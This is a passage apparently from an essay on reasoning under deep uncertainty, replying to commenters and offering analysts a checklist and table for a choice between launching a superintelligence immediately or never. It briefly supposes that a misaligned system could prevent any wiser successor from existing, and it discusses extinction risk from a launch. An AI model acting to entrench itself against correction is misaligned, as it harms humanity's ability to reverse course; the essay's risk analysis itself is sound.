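Vasco Grilo, whose estimates of the welfare of soil animals had prompted the post, questioned its comparison of humanity to a newborn with a long life ahead. He argued that a newborn who wanted to maximise her lifetime welfare couldn't do anything that other newborns don't do. He thinks people with little foresight should focus on helping those closer to them, even if they ultimately care about the whole future.

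Buhler's objection is the hardest to answer. Trying to preserve humanity so that it can work out what matters is already a bet that its survival will do more good than harm. That still seems a better bet than acting now on a guess about atoms, because a surviving civilisation can change its mind.

That advantage disappears if the decision is irreversible, so we can't use the approach to decide when to launch a superintelligence. One person might want to launch early because the system could be the wiser successor that answers our questions. Another might want to wait because a misaligned system could prevent any wiser successor from existing. The approach gives both a reason to prefer a launch that people can still reverse, if such a launch is possible.

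### A checklist for analysts

Each of these approaches works better if readers know which questions are still open. An analyst who sets arcane considerations aside should therefore:

- name each consideration she has left out;
- say whether it would change a parameter, add a term or remove the comparison;
- give her reason for leaving it out, without treating an unknown effect as zero;
- where a test is possible, say what answer would reverse the recommendation, and check combinations of answers too;
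- say what would make her reopen the question, and which decisions should wait until someone has done so.

For the choice between launching immediately and never launching, with an assumed 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, three of the entries might look like this:

| Set aside | Why | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown of our simulation at launch (changes a parameter) | The choice reverses only if the probability is above 96 per cent | A reason to expect a continuing risk of shutdown after launch |
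| Harm to existing outsiders (adds a term) | Nobody has a usable estimate | A credible argument that the expected harm from a failed launch exceeds 5,400 years of life per living human |
| Infinite lifespans (removes the comparison) | There is no agreed way to compare them | A widely accepted rule for comparing them, or evidence that launching changes the chance of an infinite life |
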